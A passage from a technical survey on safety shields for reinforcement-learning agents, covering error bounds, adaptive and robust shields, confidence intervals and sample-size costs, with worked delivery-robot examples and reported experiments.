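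Other ways of redistributing the blocked probability can exceed the limit sooner. Suppose the robot drives forward with probability 0.99, turns around with probability 0.001 and takes a blocked action with probability 0.009. Rescaling gives both permitted actions a ratio of 1.009. Dividing the blocked probability equally adds 0.0045 to each, which raises the probability of turning around to 0.0055, a ratio of 5.5. The shield then makes the robot turn around more often, even though that is the action with the least data.

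D is a maximum over all states, so one intervention is enough to break the condition. The robot's shield changes its behavior only at the junction, but the theorem treats it like a shield that multiplies probabilities by 10 at every step. For tasks that end with the episode, the telescoping argument makes better use of the fact that interventions are rare. The gap at the start is at most the expected total error over an episode of the shielded robot. The probability that it follows a given path is the old probability times the importance ratios along that path. If the shield intervenes at most k times per episode, removes at most q each time and rescales, then

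gap at the start ≤ L_P/ξ(reset) × 1/(1 − q)ᵏ,

where L_P and ξ(reset) are the values without the shield. For the robot, k = 1 and q = 0.9, so the bound is 0.049 × 10 = 0.49, which is again the true gap.

An engineer could have computed this bound before switching on the shield and seen that the failure rate might be 50% rather than the predicted 1%. But the factor grows quickly with the number of interventions. Five interventions that each remove half the probability would multiply the bound by 32, to 1.57. Any uncertainty in the estimate of the old loss grows by the same factor.

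### Actions that the old policy never took

*Deep SPI* also requires the old and new policies to take the same set of actions in every state, a condition called equal support. A shield violates this condition because it gives blocked actions probability zero. The theorem also sets a lower limit of 2 − C on the ratios, where C is their upper limit. A blocked action has a ratio of zero, which is below the lower limit because C is less than 2.

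Neither violation affects the bound. The proof uses equal support only in step 2, where it converts averages over the new policy's actions into averages over the old policy's. This only requires that the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new one takes. Blocking only removes actions, so this requirement still holds. The proof never uses the lower limit. Delgrange and colleagues need equal support and the lower limit for a different theorem, which shows that repeated small updates converge to the best policy if every policy keeps trying all actions.

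The bound doesn't cover a fallback action that the old policy never took, because L_P gives such an action no weight. This gap doesn't show up in D, which is defined only over actions that the old policy takes. The same problem arises when a designer removes a shield. If all the data come from the shielded agent, the actions it could not take have an old probability of zero, so the bound doesn't cover the effect of permitting them again.

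The theorem also requires the new policy to choose actions based on φ(s) alone. A shield that looks up risks in the abstraction meets this condition if the agent's own policy does. A shield that tracks history, like the one by Heck and colleagues, does not meet it unless the state includes that history.

### Results on Atari games

Delgrange and colleagues tested their algorithm on 57 Atari games with added randomness. It scored higher in aggregate than PPO, with or without the DeepMDP losses, and its transition loss averaged 0.14 lower than that of the DeepMDP version. In one variant, the policy trained entirely on runs simulated in the model. This variant learned to play several games but scored lower overall.

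These scores measure return, and the experiments included no shield and no safety specification. The theorem also does not cover these scores, because it requires importance ratios to stay below 1.0101 at the discount factor used, 0.99, and the training method discourages only ratios above 1.1. The maze experiment, however, set the limit according to the theorem. Delgrange and colleagues name shielding as a direction for future work.

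## Measuring the error again with the shield switched on

At γ = 0.99, the *Deep SPI* theorem covers only shields that remove less than 1% of the action probability in every state. An engineer can avoid this limit by collecting new data with the shield switched on. She pauses the agent's learning, so that the agent and shield form one fixed policy, and estimates L_P from runs of that policy. The bounds for an unchanged policy then apply to the shielded agent, provided that its choices depend only on φ(s). She can also use the new data to improve the model, compute a new shield and repeat the process.

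### Two rounds with the delivery robot

Suppose each round lasts 1,000 episodes, the engineer refits the model after the first round, and the refitted model has the correct risk for the dock edge.

| | Route | Predicted failure rate | True failure rate | L_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Ramp 90%, dock edge 10% | 9.1% | 14% | 0.00049 |
| First round, shield from the original model | Dock edge | 1% | 50% | 0.0245 |
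| Second round, shield from the refitted model | Ramp | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The new measurement reveals the error quickly, because the robot falls about ten times in the first 20 episodes. In the second round, the shield sends the robot down the ramp, as it would with the true probabilities. The dock edge's share of the steps drops from 5% to zero. The loss of 0.0245 applies to a policy the robot no longer follows, so the error needs to be measured again each time the shield is rebuilt.

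The correction also comes with extra falls in the first round, when the robot falls about 500 times, compared with 140 without a shield. Each later round prevents only 40 falls, so it takes nine to make up for the first. The engineer could stop the first round after 20 episodes, but short rounds have drawbacks too, as experiments described below show.

### Wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked actions

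The shield allowed the dangerous action at the dock edge, so the robot took it, and data from its falls corrected the error. When the shield wrongly blocks an action, the robot collects no such data, so the error can persist.

Suppose the warehouse also has a side door with a true risk of 1%, which the model estimates at 20%. In the second round the shield still picks the ramp, because the model estimates its risk at only 10%. The measured L_P is still zero, because the model is exact everywhere the robot goes. More rounds give the same result, and the robot keeps falling in 10% of episodes when using the side door would reduce that to 1%.

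Bad luck can cause such an error. If the robot tries the side door ten times before the engineer computes the first shield, it has a 9.6% chance of falling at least once. The estimated risk is then 10% or more, and the shield blocks the door. Of a hundred equally safe routes, the shield would block about ten. On a route with a true risk of 10%, the robot gets through ten tries without falling 35% of the time, but it then keeps using the route and the estimate rises. Repetition therefore removes many of the errors that make a shield too permissive but leaves those that make it too cautious.

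Even a wrongly allowed action may take a long time to correct. If a hazard occurs in one episode out of 10,000, ten rounds of 1,000 episodes have a 37% chance of missing it. If φ merges a dangerous state with a harmless one, new data change only the estimate of the merged state's average risk.

One remedy is to let the robot ignore the shield occasionally. If it picks one of the three routes at random in 5% of episodes, it tries each about 17 times per round. That is usually enough to show that the side door is safe enough to use, and the failure rate then drops from 10% to about 2%. More than 40% of the remaining falls come from trying the dock edge again, although the model already estimates that route's risk correctly.

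### What repetition guarantees in theory

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed this kind of loop for controllers in general, without shields. They first considered an engineer who collects data once, fits a model and computes a policy from it. Apart from errors in the planning itself, that policy costs more than any other policy by at most

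½ (c_learned + c_other) · H · ε.

Here ε is the model's average error on the data and H is a constant that depends on the discount factor and the range of costs. Each c is the largest ratio between how often a policy takes some action in some state and how often that combination occurs in the data. For the shielded robot at the dock edge, this ratio is 5% to 0.1%, or 50.

The engineer can't know c_learned in advance because the policy depends on the model. Ross and Bagnell expect it to be large in practice. If the model underestimates the cost of a rarely explored region, planning favors policies that go there.

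In their iterative method, half of each new batch comes from running the current policy and half from a separate exploration distribution. The engineer adds the batch to all earlier data and refits the model. The bound becomes c_other · H · ε, where ε is now the average error over the rounds. It no longer includes the factor c_learned because the data always include the current policy's behavior.

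But c_other remains, and it depends on the exploration data. If those data never include the side door, as happens when the shield also restricts exploration, c_other is infinite for any policy that uses that door, so the bound does not rule out that such a policy is far better.

The guarantee covers the best policy found in any round, or a random mix of the policies from all rounds. It covers the last policy only if the visited states settle into a stable distribution, which Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee. In their experiments with a simulated helicopter, an earlier method that used expert demonstrations only in the first round improved at first and then plateaued. They attribute this to the lack of exploration data in later rounds.

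### Adaptive shields in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested the loop with shields, with an update every 1,000 episodes by default. Their program starts with a list of the possible transitions, so it only has to estimate their probabilities. A hazard missing from that list would stay missing however long the loop ran.

| Environment | States | Task | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from another plane | The other plane changes altitude at random |
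| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal | Slipping toward the predator |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals | Slipping into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose one of two roads | The better-paid road is unsafe |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | Being dragged into the well |

The experiments compared 21 configurations, each run 100 times. The default shield has a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of 100 steps. If no action meets the threshold, it allows every action whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. The two baselines were an unshielded agent penalized for each violation and an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

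The program can estimate transition probabilities as single numbers, as intervals that contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence, or as intervals that need less data but carry no such guarantee. A shield can assume either the worst or the best values in the intervals.

In most environments, agents with the default adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, especially in Crossroads and Gravity, where the rewards outweighed the penalty.

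In Gravity, 99.2% of the trained policies' episodes were unsafe without a shield, and the average reward was 30.35. The shield with the true probabilities reduced the unsafe share to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. With the default adaptive shield, the unsafe share was 3.9% and the reward was 8.27. The two shields were about equally safe, so much of the reward lost with the adaptive shield probably comes from actions it blocked unnecessarily.

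Early estimates also affected where the agents went. With no data, the worst-case risk of almost every action is near 1, so all actions look about equally bad and the fallback rule allows nearly all of them. The single-number method starts with nine imaginary observations of each possible next state. It therefore gives each outcome of an untried action with two possible outcomes a 50% probability, so actions that lead away from danger look clearly better and the fallback allows little else. This may explain why the map of visited states for Antlion shows that the agent with single estimates hardly left its starting area.

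The average TV between true and estimated probabilities fell mostly at the first update. It weights every state and action equally and leaves out transitions that are certain. For worst-case shields, it compares the true probabilities with the pessimistic ones the shield uses to make decisions, so it includes deliberate caution as well as ignorance. L_P would give most weight to the agent's usual route, so it could keep falling while this average hardly moved. Brorholt and colleagues do not aim for a perfect model everywhere, because exploring rarely visited transitions is risky.

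They expected the loop to get stuck in some cases, because a shield can't distinguish an action the data show is risky from one with too little data to judge. Their agents therefore ignore the shield on 5% of steps, which helped in Antlion and Gravity. For future work, they suggest directing exploration toward poorly known actions, or starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter.

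More frequent updates did not reliably help. The table gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the final policies. It omits Crossroads because the results there did not change.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
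| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

In Antlion, updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 more than doubled the share of unsafe episodes and turned a positive reward into a negative one. A plausible reason is that the agent explores most freely before the first update, so a short first round provides little data for the next shield. That shield then limits what data the agent can collect later. In Sinkholes, however, frequent updates produced the highest rewards, and the paper finds no single best interval.

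### Shields that treat the unknown as safe

A shield can also avoid blocking exploration by allowing every action until the data show that the action is dangerous. It can then prevent violations only after similar ones have happened.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) started with no model and a shield that allowed every action. After every 1,000 episodes, they learned a new MDP, including its states, from all recorded runs and computed a new shield. They tested this on 24 grid worlds with slippery tiles and pits, and repeated each experiment 30 times. On mid-sized maps where the direct route runs past pits, agents with and without shields consistently fell into the pits at first. The shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded agents took about twice as long. On maps where the pits were farther from the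 best routes, the shield made hardly any difference.

During training, Tappler and colleagues' program treats an untried action as leaving the agent's safety unchanged. For the final shield, they propose assuming instead that an untried action leads to a violation. They note that this stricter assumption would prohibit exploration during training. Switching assumptions changes which actions the agent may take, so an estimate of L_P made during training would not describe the agent with its final shield.

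*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also lets the agent try unseen actions, but its shield generalizes from past accidents. The program records the agent's runs as a tree and merges branches that appear to behave alike. If an action caused an accident in one branch, the shield can block it in a similar situation before the agent has tried it there. Merging on little evidence would make safe actions look dangerous, so the program merges two branches only if they share sufficiently long sequences of behavior.

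They prove that the shield prevents every violation if the learned model covers everything the real system can do. The learning algorithm finds such a model once the data contain a certain collection of runs, called a characteristic set. But the shield interferes with exploration, so the data may never contain that set, even after unlimited training.

Waga and colleagues argue that the shield can still become safe in the limit if the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. The data will then eventually contain a characteristic set for the part of the system that remains accessible under the shield. A model of that part is enough to identify any dangerous action the shield still allows. States reachable only through blocked actions can remain unknown, because the agent doesn't visit them.

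This argument covers only safety, so a wrongly blocked action can stay blocked forever. It also assumes that the shield is fixed, although new data can change it, and it does not bound the number of accidents before the shield becomes safe. The method further assumes that the system is deterministic given the actions of both the agent and the environment.

In all seven of their test environments, the shield reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behavior. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing task, but in a grid shared with another robot the number only fell from 6,996 to 5,623. In the grid, the best controllers trained with the shield were also safe in fewer test episodes than those trained without it (73% compared with 80%), and the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration by generalizing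 too far. In a taxi task, by contrast, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100% with the shield.

### Separate data for growing and certifying

Heck and colleagues write that adaptive methods, combined with their own shields, could provide provable safety if there were formal guarantees on the model's accuracy. Repeated rebuilding makes such guarantees harder to obtain. A shield tends to look safer than it is on the data used to choose it, so certifying it requires fresh data.

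Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, built this separation into the loop. Their shield uses a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The aim is to enlarge the set as data accumulate. Each update works as follows:

1. The shielded agent trains and collects "grow" data.
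2. The program starts with all states that satisfy the safety rule and uses the grow data to remove those from which staying inside looks too unlikely. It repeats this until no more states drop out. The remaining states form a candidate set.
3. The engineer collects a new batch of certification data, which the program uses neither for training the agent nor for finding the candidate.
4. From the certification data alone, the program computes a cautious lower limit on the probability of staying inside for every state in the candidate set.
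5. If every state passes, the new set replaces the old one. Otherwise the old shield stays in use.

The proof relies on the order of these steps. The certification data are independent of the grow data, so the candidate can be treated as a fixed set during certification. If the lower limits hold with 95% confidence for any fixed set, they also hold for the candidate, however the program found it. The probability of certifying an unsafe set in one update is therefore at most 5%.

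The certification runs can take place at the same time as training, but to be independent they need their own copy of the environment, fresh starting states and a policy chosen in advance. That policy must not depend on the current agent or shield, so the newest shield can't protect these runs.

The policy also need not visit states in the same proportions as the deployed agent, because the lower limits apply to every state and action and are not averages over ξ. They rest on the strong assumption that the transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, which means data from one region can limit the error in another. Hashimoto and colleagues also assume that someone supplies a safe shield at the start, so their method avoids the unprotected first round of the other methods.

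Each update needs a fresh batch of samples, and the allowed error probability has to cover all the rounds together. With 95% confidence in each of 20 rounds, the chance of at least one wrong guarantee can be as high as 64%. To keep the total at 5%, the engineer can allow each round an error probability of 0.25%. For an upper limit on L_P with a margin of 0.01, this doubles the number of independent samples per round, from 14,979 to 29,958. If she doesn't know how many rounds there will be, she can allow round i an error probability of 5% divided by i(i + 1), because these values never add up to more than 5%. The twentieth round then needs about 45,200 samples.

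An optional rule in the scheme accepts a new set only if it contains the old one. This prevents noise in the estimates from shrinking the set, but it also keeps any state that an earlier round certified by mistake, so wrongly allowed states can persist just as wrongly blocked ones can.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a modified version of the MountainCar task, in which the car can leave the permitted range. With a deep Q-network, a standard learning method, the shield raised the number of training runs without violations from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With another method, SARSA, the shield improved safety by the same amount, but the number of runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20. The car has to build up speed to climb the hill, and the shield restricts fast movement near the boundary. The experiment does not test the 95%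 guarantee, because the shields' margins came from a tuning parameter rather than the confidence levels in the theorem.

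## Bounds that hold at every state, and their price in samples

Hashimoto and colleagues' certificate covers every state, but only because they assume that the transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. If the model has finitely many states, an engineer can get a uniform bound, one that holds at every state and action at once, without that assumption. She tries every action in every state many times and calculates how far each transition probability could be from its observed frequency. She then bases the shield on the most dangerous probabilities that her data allow.

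### An interval for every transition

Suppose the robot takes the same action n times in the same state and ends up in a particular next state k times. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of transition probabilities that fit this count. Its upper limit is the transition probability at which k or fewer occurrences have a chance of τ/2, and its lower limit is the one at which k or more have that chance. Whatever the true transition probability is, the interval contains it with probability at least 1 − τ.

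If the robot passes the dock edge 20 times without falling, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a fall runs from 0 to 16.8%. Hoeffding's inequality, used above for the average loss, gives an upper limit of 30.4%. Its limit is higher because it has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, while Clopper-Pearson uses the exact probabilities of the counts. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) calculates how many samples each method needs for whole models. Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.28 times as many on average, even though the calculation assumes transition probabilities of ½, where the two methods differ less than they do for rare events.

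A model has many intervals, and any of them can miss the true value. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. For 95% confidence that 20,000 intervals all contain their true values, each may miss with probability 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. If the robot never falls, a single interval needs 72 tries to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and one of 20,000 intervals needs 265, less than four times as many.

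### The worst case inside the intervals

The intervals turn the model into a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. To find the lowest risk that a policy can guarantee, one now takes the worst member of each set before choosing the best action:

Vₖ(s) = minₐ maxₚ Σ p(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here p ranges over all distributions that fit the intervals for s and a. The maximum is easy to compute by giving every next state its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability in order of risk, riskiest first, up to each state's upper limit.

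In the first section's example, the agent reaches the slippery patch with probability 0.1 and falls there with probability 0.3, so the true risk is 3%, below the 5% threshold. The table shows what a robust shield does if the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities and each interval has 95% confidence.

| Samples per action | Upper limit for reaching the patch | Upper limit for falling there | Worst-case risk | Decision |
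|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 40.0% | 7.0% | Block |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 33.0% | 4.0% | Allow |

As long as every interval contains the true probability, the worst-case risk is never below the true risk, so every action the shield allows has a true risk within the threshold. With too few samples, the shield blocks harmless actions.

### Why the guarantee survives a change of policy

The probability that the robot falls at the dock edge does not depend on how often it goes there. A new shield or further training changes the stationary distribution ξ, and therefore the average loss L_P, but not the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). So an interval that contains the true probability before the change still contains it afterwards.

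Suppose the engineer sends the robot along each route 20 times and sees two falls on the ramp and ten at the dock edge. The 95% intervals are 1.2% to 31.7% for the ramp and 27.2% to 72.8% for the dock edge. Both upper bounds exceed a 5% threshold, so the shield picks the route with the lower one, the ramp. The original model's figure of 1% for the dock edge is far below that route's interval. Forty runs are enough to avoid the mistake that raised the failure rate to 50%, because half of them are on the route the robot seldom takes.

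This argument requires each state of the model to have its own transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let their shield work on an abstraction only if it is exact, meaning that real states that share an abstract state have the same safety labels and available actions, and lead to each next abstract state with the same probability.

A learned embedding φ will rarely satisfy this. Suppose φ merges the dry ramp with the wet one, where the robot slips 20% of the time. If the robot uses both equally often, 10,000 samples give a 95% interval of about 9.4% to 10.6% for the slip probability. A shield that then sends the robot only to the wet ramp raises the true slip probability to 20%, far outside the interval. The transition probabilities of an inexact abstraction depend on the policy, and more samples only narrow the interval around the old value.

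### The price in samples

To compare the number of samples required with the number required to estimate an average loss, suppose a model has 1,000 states, four actions and five possible next states for each state-action pair. The engineer wants the TV between observed and true probabilities to be at most 0.01 for all 4,000 pairs, with 95% confidence overall.

The TV is a maximum over events, and five next states can form 2⁵ = 32 events, of which two are trivial (the impossible event and the certain one). For each of the other 30, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency is too high by ε or more to exp(−2nε²). By the union bound, the TV reaches ε with probability at most 30 · exp(−2nε²). This is the L1 deviation inequality, named after the L1 distance, which is twice the TV. If each pair may fail with probability 0.05/4,000, the number of samples per pair is

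n = ln(30 × 4,000/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 73,500,

which comes to about 294 million samples in all. Estimating one average loss with the same margin and confidence takes about 22,000. Most of the difference arises because the engineer runs 4,000 tests instead of one. The stricter confidence and the extra events together add only a factor of 3.4. The total therefore grows slightly faster than the number of states, and a model with a million states would need about 430 billion samples.

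Even an error of 0.01 at every state can be too large, since these errors can add up to 1 over an episode of 100 steps. Guaranteeing a failure rate to within 0.05 this way would require an error of at most 0.0005 at each state. That takes 400 times as many samples, or about 118 billion.

A robust shield can often work with fewer samples, because only errors that affect the risk matter. Far from any hazard, all next states are about equally safe, so rough probabilities are enough. They are also enough for a very dangerous action. Ten falls in 20 tries at the dock edge show that the risk is above 5%, even at the strict confidence level for 20,000 intervals. Measuring that probability with 73,500 tries would mean about 36,700 falls.

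On nine verification problems, Meggendorfer and colleagues matched the standard method's precision with half as many samples at worst and less than 1% as many at best. They did this by using tighter intervals and leaving out probabilities that could not affect the answer. The answer to each problem was a single number, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal. A shield needs the risk of every action it might allow, so it can leave out fewer probabilities.

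All these counts assume that the engineer can start the environment in any state. A simulator may allow this, but the guarantee then applies to the warehouse only if the simulator matches it. A real robot has to travel to each state. If it visits a state once in a million steps, collecting 73,500 samples of one action there takes about 73.5 billion steps, even if it takes that action on every visit. At ten steps per second, that is more than 230 years. A policy that heads straight for the state could be much faster, but if the state is rare because it is dangerous, the engineer would be deliberately steering the robot into danger. In continuous spaces, exact states hardly ever recur, so she cannot collect repeated samples this way.

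### Stopping when the intervals look good

An engineer who doesn't know how many samples she needs will probably collect some, compute the intervals, and continue if they are too wide. Neither Clopper-Pearson intervals nor Hoeffding's inequality is valid when used this way. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that if she recomputes the interval after every sample and never adjusts τ, then for some true probabilities and small enough τ the interval is certain to exclude the true probability at some point. This happens because the observed frequency keeps fluctuating and occasionally strays further from the true probability than the interval's width covers. They found that most earlier methods for verifying unknown MDPs reused their confidence level in this way, which invalidates the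 correctness proofs.

Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. The engineer can then stop sampling whenever she likes. Dividing τ among the checks also works, but it ignores the fact that successive estimates share most of their data. Better constructions use this overlap. With these and a more selective way of sampling, Kueffner and colleagues needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the earlier method that had a valid proof.

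The problem also affects adaptive shields. Brorholt and colleagues divide the allowed error among the transitions but not among the shield's updates, so their PAC intervals are not guaranteed to hold throughout training. The number of visits to a state can also depend on earlier outcomes there. If a few early falls make the shield block a route, sampling of that route stops when the estimate is at its worst.

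### Transitions that never appear in the data

If an outcome never occurs in n tries, the upper limit for its probability is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n). This is above zero for every n, so no number of samples can prove that a transition is absent. After a million tries without the outcome, for example, the 95% upper limit is still 0.0000037.

A robot that runs forever is certain to fall eventually if each step can cause a fall with some fixed probability, however small, but it never falls if there is no transition to a fall. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, sampling cannot give PAC guarantees for reaching a state when time is unlimited.

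A fixed horizon helps, because a very rare transition then adds little risk. But if the engineer doesn't know which transitions exist, any of the 1,000 states could follow any of the 4,000 state-action pairs, so the model needs four million intervals. Even if the robot has tried every action 1,000 times in every state and has never fallen, at the confidence level that many intervals require, each action could still cause a fall with probability up to 1.9%. Over 100 steps the worst-case risk is about 85%, so the shield would reject every action.

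Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the transition graph is known, meaning the list of transitions with a probability above zero. A weaker assumption is that every transition that exists has at least a minimum probability p_min. Under this assumption, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower limits on the probabilities of all next states observed so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, there isn't enough probability left for another transition, and the engineer can treat the list as complete, at the stated confidence.

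With p_min = 0.01 and four million intervals, an action that always has the same result passes this test after 1,880 samples. An action with five equally likely results needs about 1.3 million, because each of the five lower limits falls slightly short. Directly calculating the chance of missing a transition requires far fewer samples in such cases. A transition with a probability of at least 0.01 stays unseen in n samples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, and an action can have at most 100 such transitions. Sampling each of the 4,000 pairs 1,582 times is therefore enough for 95% confidence that no transition is missing from any of them.

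p_min must come from knowledge of the environment. If a forklift crosses the robot's path once in 10,000 passes, an engineer who assumes p_min = 0.01 will probably never see it in 1,582 samples. She then removes the collision from the model, and the worst-case calculation gives it probability zero. The assumption therefore rules out rare outcomes in advance, including the ones most important to a safety analysis.

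### A robust shield with a risk budget

The threshold shields described so far check each action separately, so an agent that takes many acceptable risks can still fail often. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead give the agent a budget, which is the violation probability that the specification still permits. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. That budget must be at least the lowest worst-case risk achievable from that state (1 for a bad state). The worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget.

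In the earlier example, the agent faces fourteen gambles in a row, each with a 5% chance of a fall and a safe way out. With a budget of 5%, the first gamble uses the whole budget (0.05 × 1), so if the agent doesn't fall, it must take the safe way out from then on. Its total risk is 5%, instead of the 51% it would face by taking all fourteen gambles. The shield also allows random choices. If the data are consistent with a risk of up to 8% for the first gamble, the agent may still take it with probability 0.05/0.08, or 62.5%.

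Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the safety requirement for all transition probabilities in the robust MDP, and that the agent always has a permitted next move. If the true probabilities are inside the learned intervals, the requirement also holds in the real environment, during and after training. The shield cannot provide protection while the samples are being collected, because that happens before it is built.

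They also prove that the shield gives up little reward. Within the robust MDP, it excludes essentially no safe policy that would earn more than the policies it allows, if the sequence of abstract states and actions determines which real states the agent passed through. In the real environment, the loss compared with the best safe policy shrinks to zero as the intervals narrow and the risk calculation becomes exact.

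The bound on this loss gives little information at realistic sample sizes. Suppose γ = 0.99, the intervals allow a TV error of 0.01, and some policy exceeds the safety requirement by five percentage points even in the worst case. The bound for discounted returns then allows a loss as large as the range of possible returns.

### Three simulated environments

The table describes the first of the two versions of each environment in which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield.

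| Environment | Task | Safety requirement | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Keep a data buffer from running empty | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps, with probability at least 50% | 1,040 |
| Color bomb gridworld | Reach colored goals on a slippery grid | Avoid all bombs, with probability at least 50% | 225 |
| Pacman | Collect coins | Avoid the ghost, with probability at least 95% | 4,624, ignoring the coins |

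In the second version of media streaming, a danger level rises and falls at random. In the second version of the gridworld, an agent that enters a bomb cell must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step, with probability at least 99%. The slippery version of Pacman requires the agent to avoid the ghost with a probability of only 50%.

At the largest sample size, 20,000 per state-action pair, even the small gridworld with its five actions takes 22.5 million samples. Besides the shields based on true probabilities and on observed frequencies, the experiments included two robust shields with 95% confidence, one that used the transition graph and one that used only p_min.

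Both robust shields met the safety requirement in the evaluations wherever Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could build them, while the shield based on observed frequencies often missed it. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no policy could guarantee even 50% safety in the worst case, so no robust shield existed. The version without the graph also needed enough samples to establish which transitions exist. With small samples, the robust agents were much safer than required and earned less reward. As the samples grew, their reward approached that of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

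The 45 evaluation episodes behind each safety figure are too few to test a requirement of 99%. A shield with a true failure rate of 2%, twice what the requirement permits, would show no failures in 45 episodes about 40% of the time. The main reason to trust the robust shields is therefore the proof, which depends on assumptions about the simulator and the transition graph.

### A shield from a fixed dataset

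Galesloot and colleagues have no simulator and cannot collect more data, so they use a fixed dataset produced by an existing policy. They compute Hoeffding intervals with 90% confidence overall and build a threshold shield for the worst case. They prove that, with at least this confidence, every action the shield allows has a true risk no higher than the threshold. The guarantee does not account for risks the agent has already taken, and it requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold in the worst case.

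Where the dataset has few or no samples, this last condition can easily fail. If an action does not occur in the data, the interval for each of its possible next states runs from almost 0 to 1. In the worst case, the agent then moves to the riskiest of these states almost every time, so the action passes only if even that state is safe enough. If no action passes, the shield allows those with about the lowest worst-case risk, and near a hazard these can be all the untried actions. The theorem does not cover states where no action passes, so it gives no guarantee for some of the states with the least data.

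Some data may not be enough either. Frozen Lake, one of the four benchmarks, has 64 states and four actions, with three possible results per action. After 100 tries of each action in each state, each probability is still uncertain by 0.22 in either direction, more than the shield's threshold of 0.2.

The intervals in the experiments also differ from those in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but the program centers each interval on an estimate that includes imaginary observations of every possible next state. With the Pacman benchmark's settings and 16 possible next states, 144 real observations of the same result would give an estimate of 0.53 and an upper limit of about 0.79, although the true probability would almost certainly be above 0.9. Such a lopsided result is unlikely in that benchmark because the ghosts move at random, and the effect shrinks with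 more data.

The benchmarks range from 26 states to about 118,000. In Pacman, the largest, the ten worst of 1,000 runs with the shield did better on average than the typical run without it, at every dataset size. One reason is that the shield also removes the most dangerous actions from the existing policy. The learning methods start from that policy, and one of them keeps to it where data are scarce.

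In some benchmarks, however, the shielded version of the existing policy got worse as the dataset grew. As the intervals narrowed, more actions fell under the fixed threshold, including some that had been better left out. Only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the returns. Their results therefore do not directly test the 90% guarantee.

### Reward lost to caution

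How much a worst-case shield reduces reward depends on the environment. In the Gravity task of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent with PAC intervals, which provide the guarantee, had no unsafe episodes, but its average reward was −2.56, compared with 8.27 for the default intervals and 19.86 for the true probabilities.

In Antlion, the PAC intervals gave a higher reward than the default (6.33 instead of 5.27) and fewer unsafe episodes (2.8% instead of 4.5%). In the aircraft task they also gave a slightly higher reward, but 8.2% of episodes were unsafe despite the threshold of 5%. The threshold applies to each action separately, and the PAC intervals sometimes stayed so wide that no action met it and the shield had to choose one anyway.

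A longer horizon also makes a worst-case shield more cautious. In Gravity, with the default intervals, a horizon of 6 steps gave a reward of 24.61 and 47.1% unsafe episodes. The reward fell to 8.27 with 4.0% unsafe episodes at 100 steps, and to 1.24 with 1.5% at 200 steps. Any shield becomes stricter with a longer horizon, because more can go wrong over more steps. A worst-case shield also assumes the least favorable probabilities at each additional step, so it can reject a route even when each estimate along it is only slightly uncertain.

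## Guarantees between the average and the worst case

A robust MDP covers every state and action at once, but only if there are finitely many and the data include each one. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so an engineer must first divide the states into cells.

### Why uniform bounds fail to scale

Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe the robot's state, and the engineer divides each range into steps of 0.1. This gives 10ᵈ cells, which is 100 for a position on the floor (two numbers), a million for six numbers and a trillion for twelve. The number of cells of a given size needed to cover a space is its covering number, and it grows exponentially with the dimension. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 everywhere, as in the previous section, takes about 430 billion samples for a million cells with four actions.

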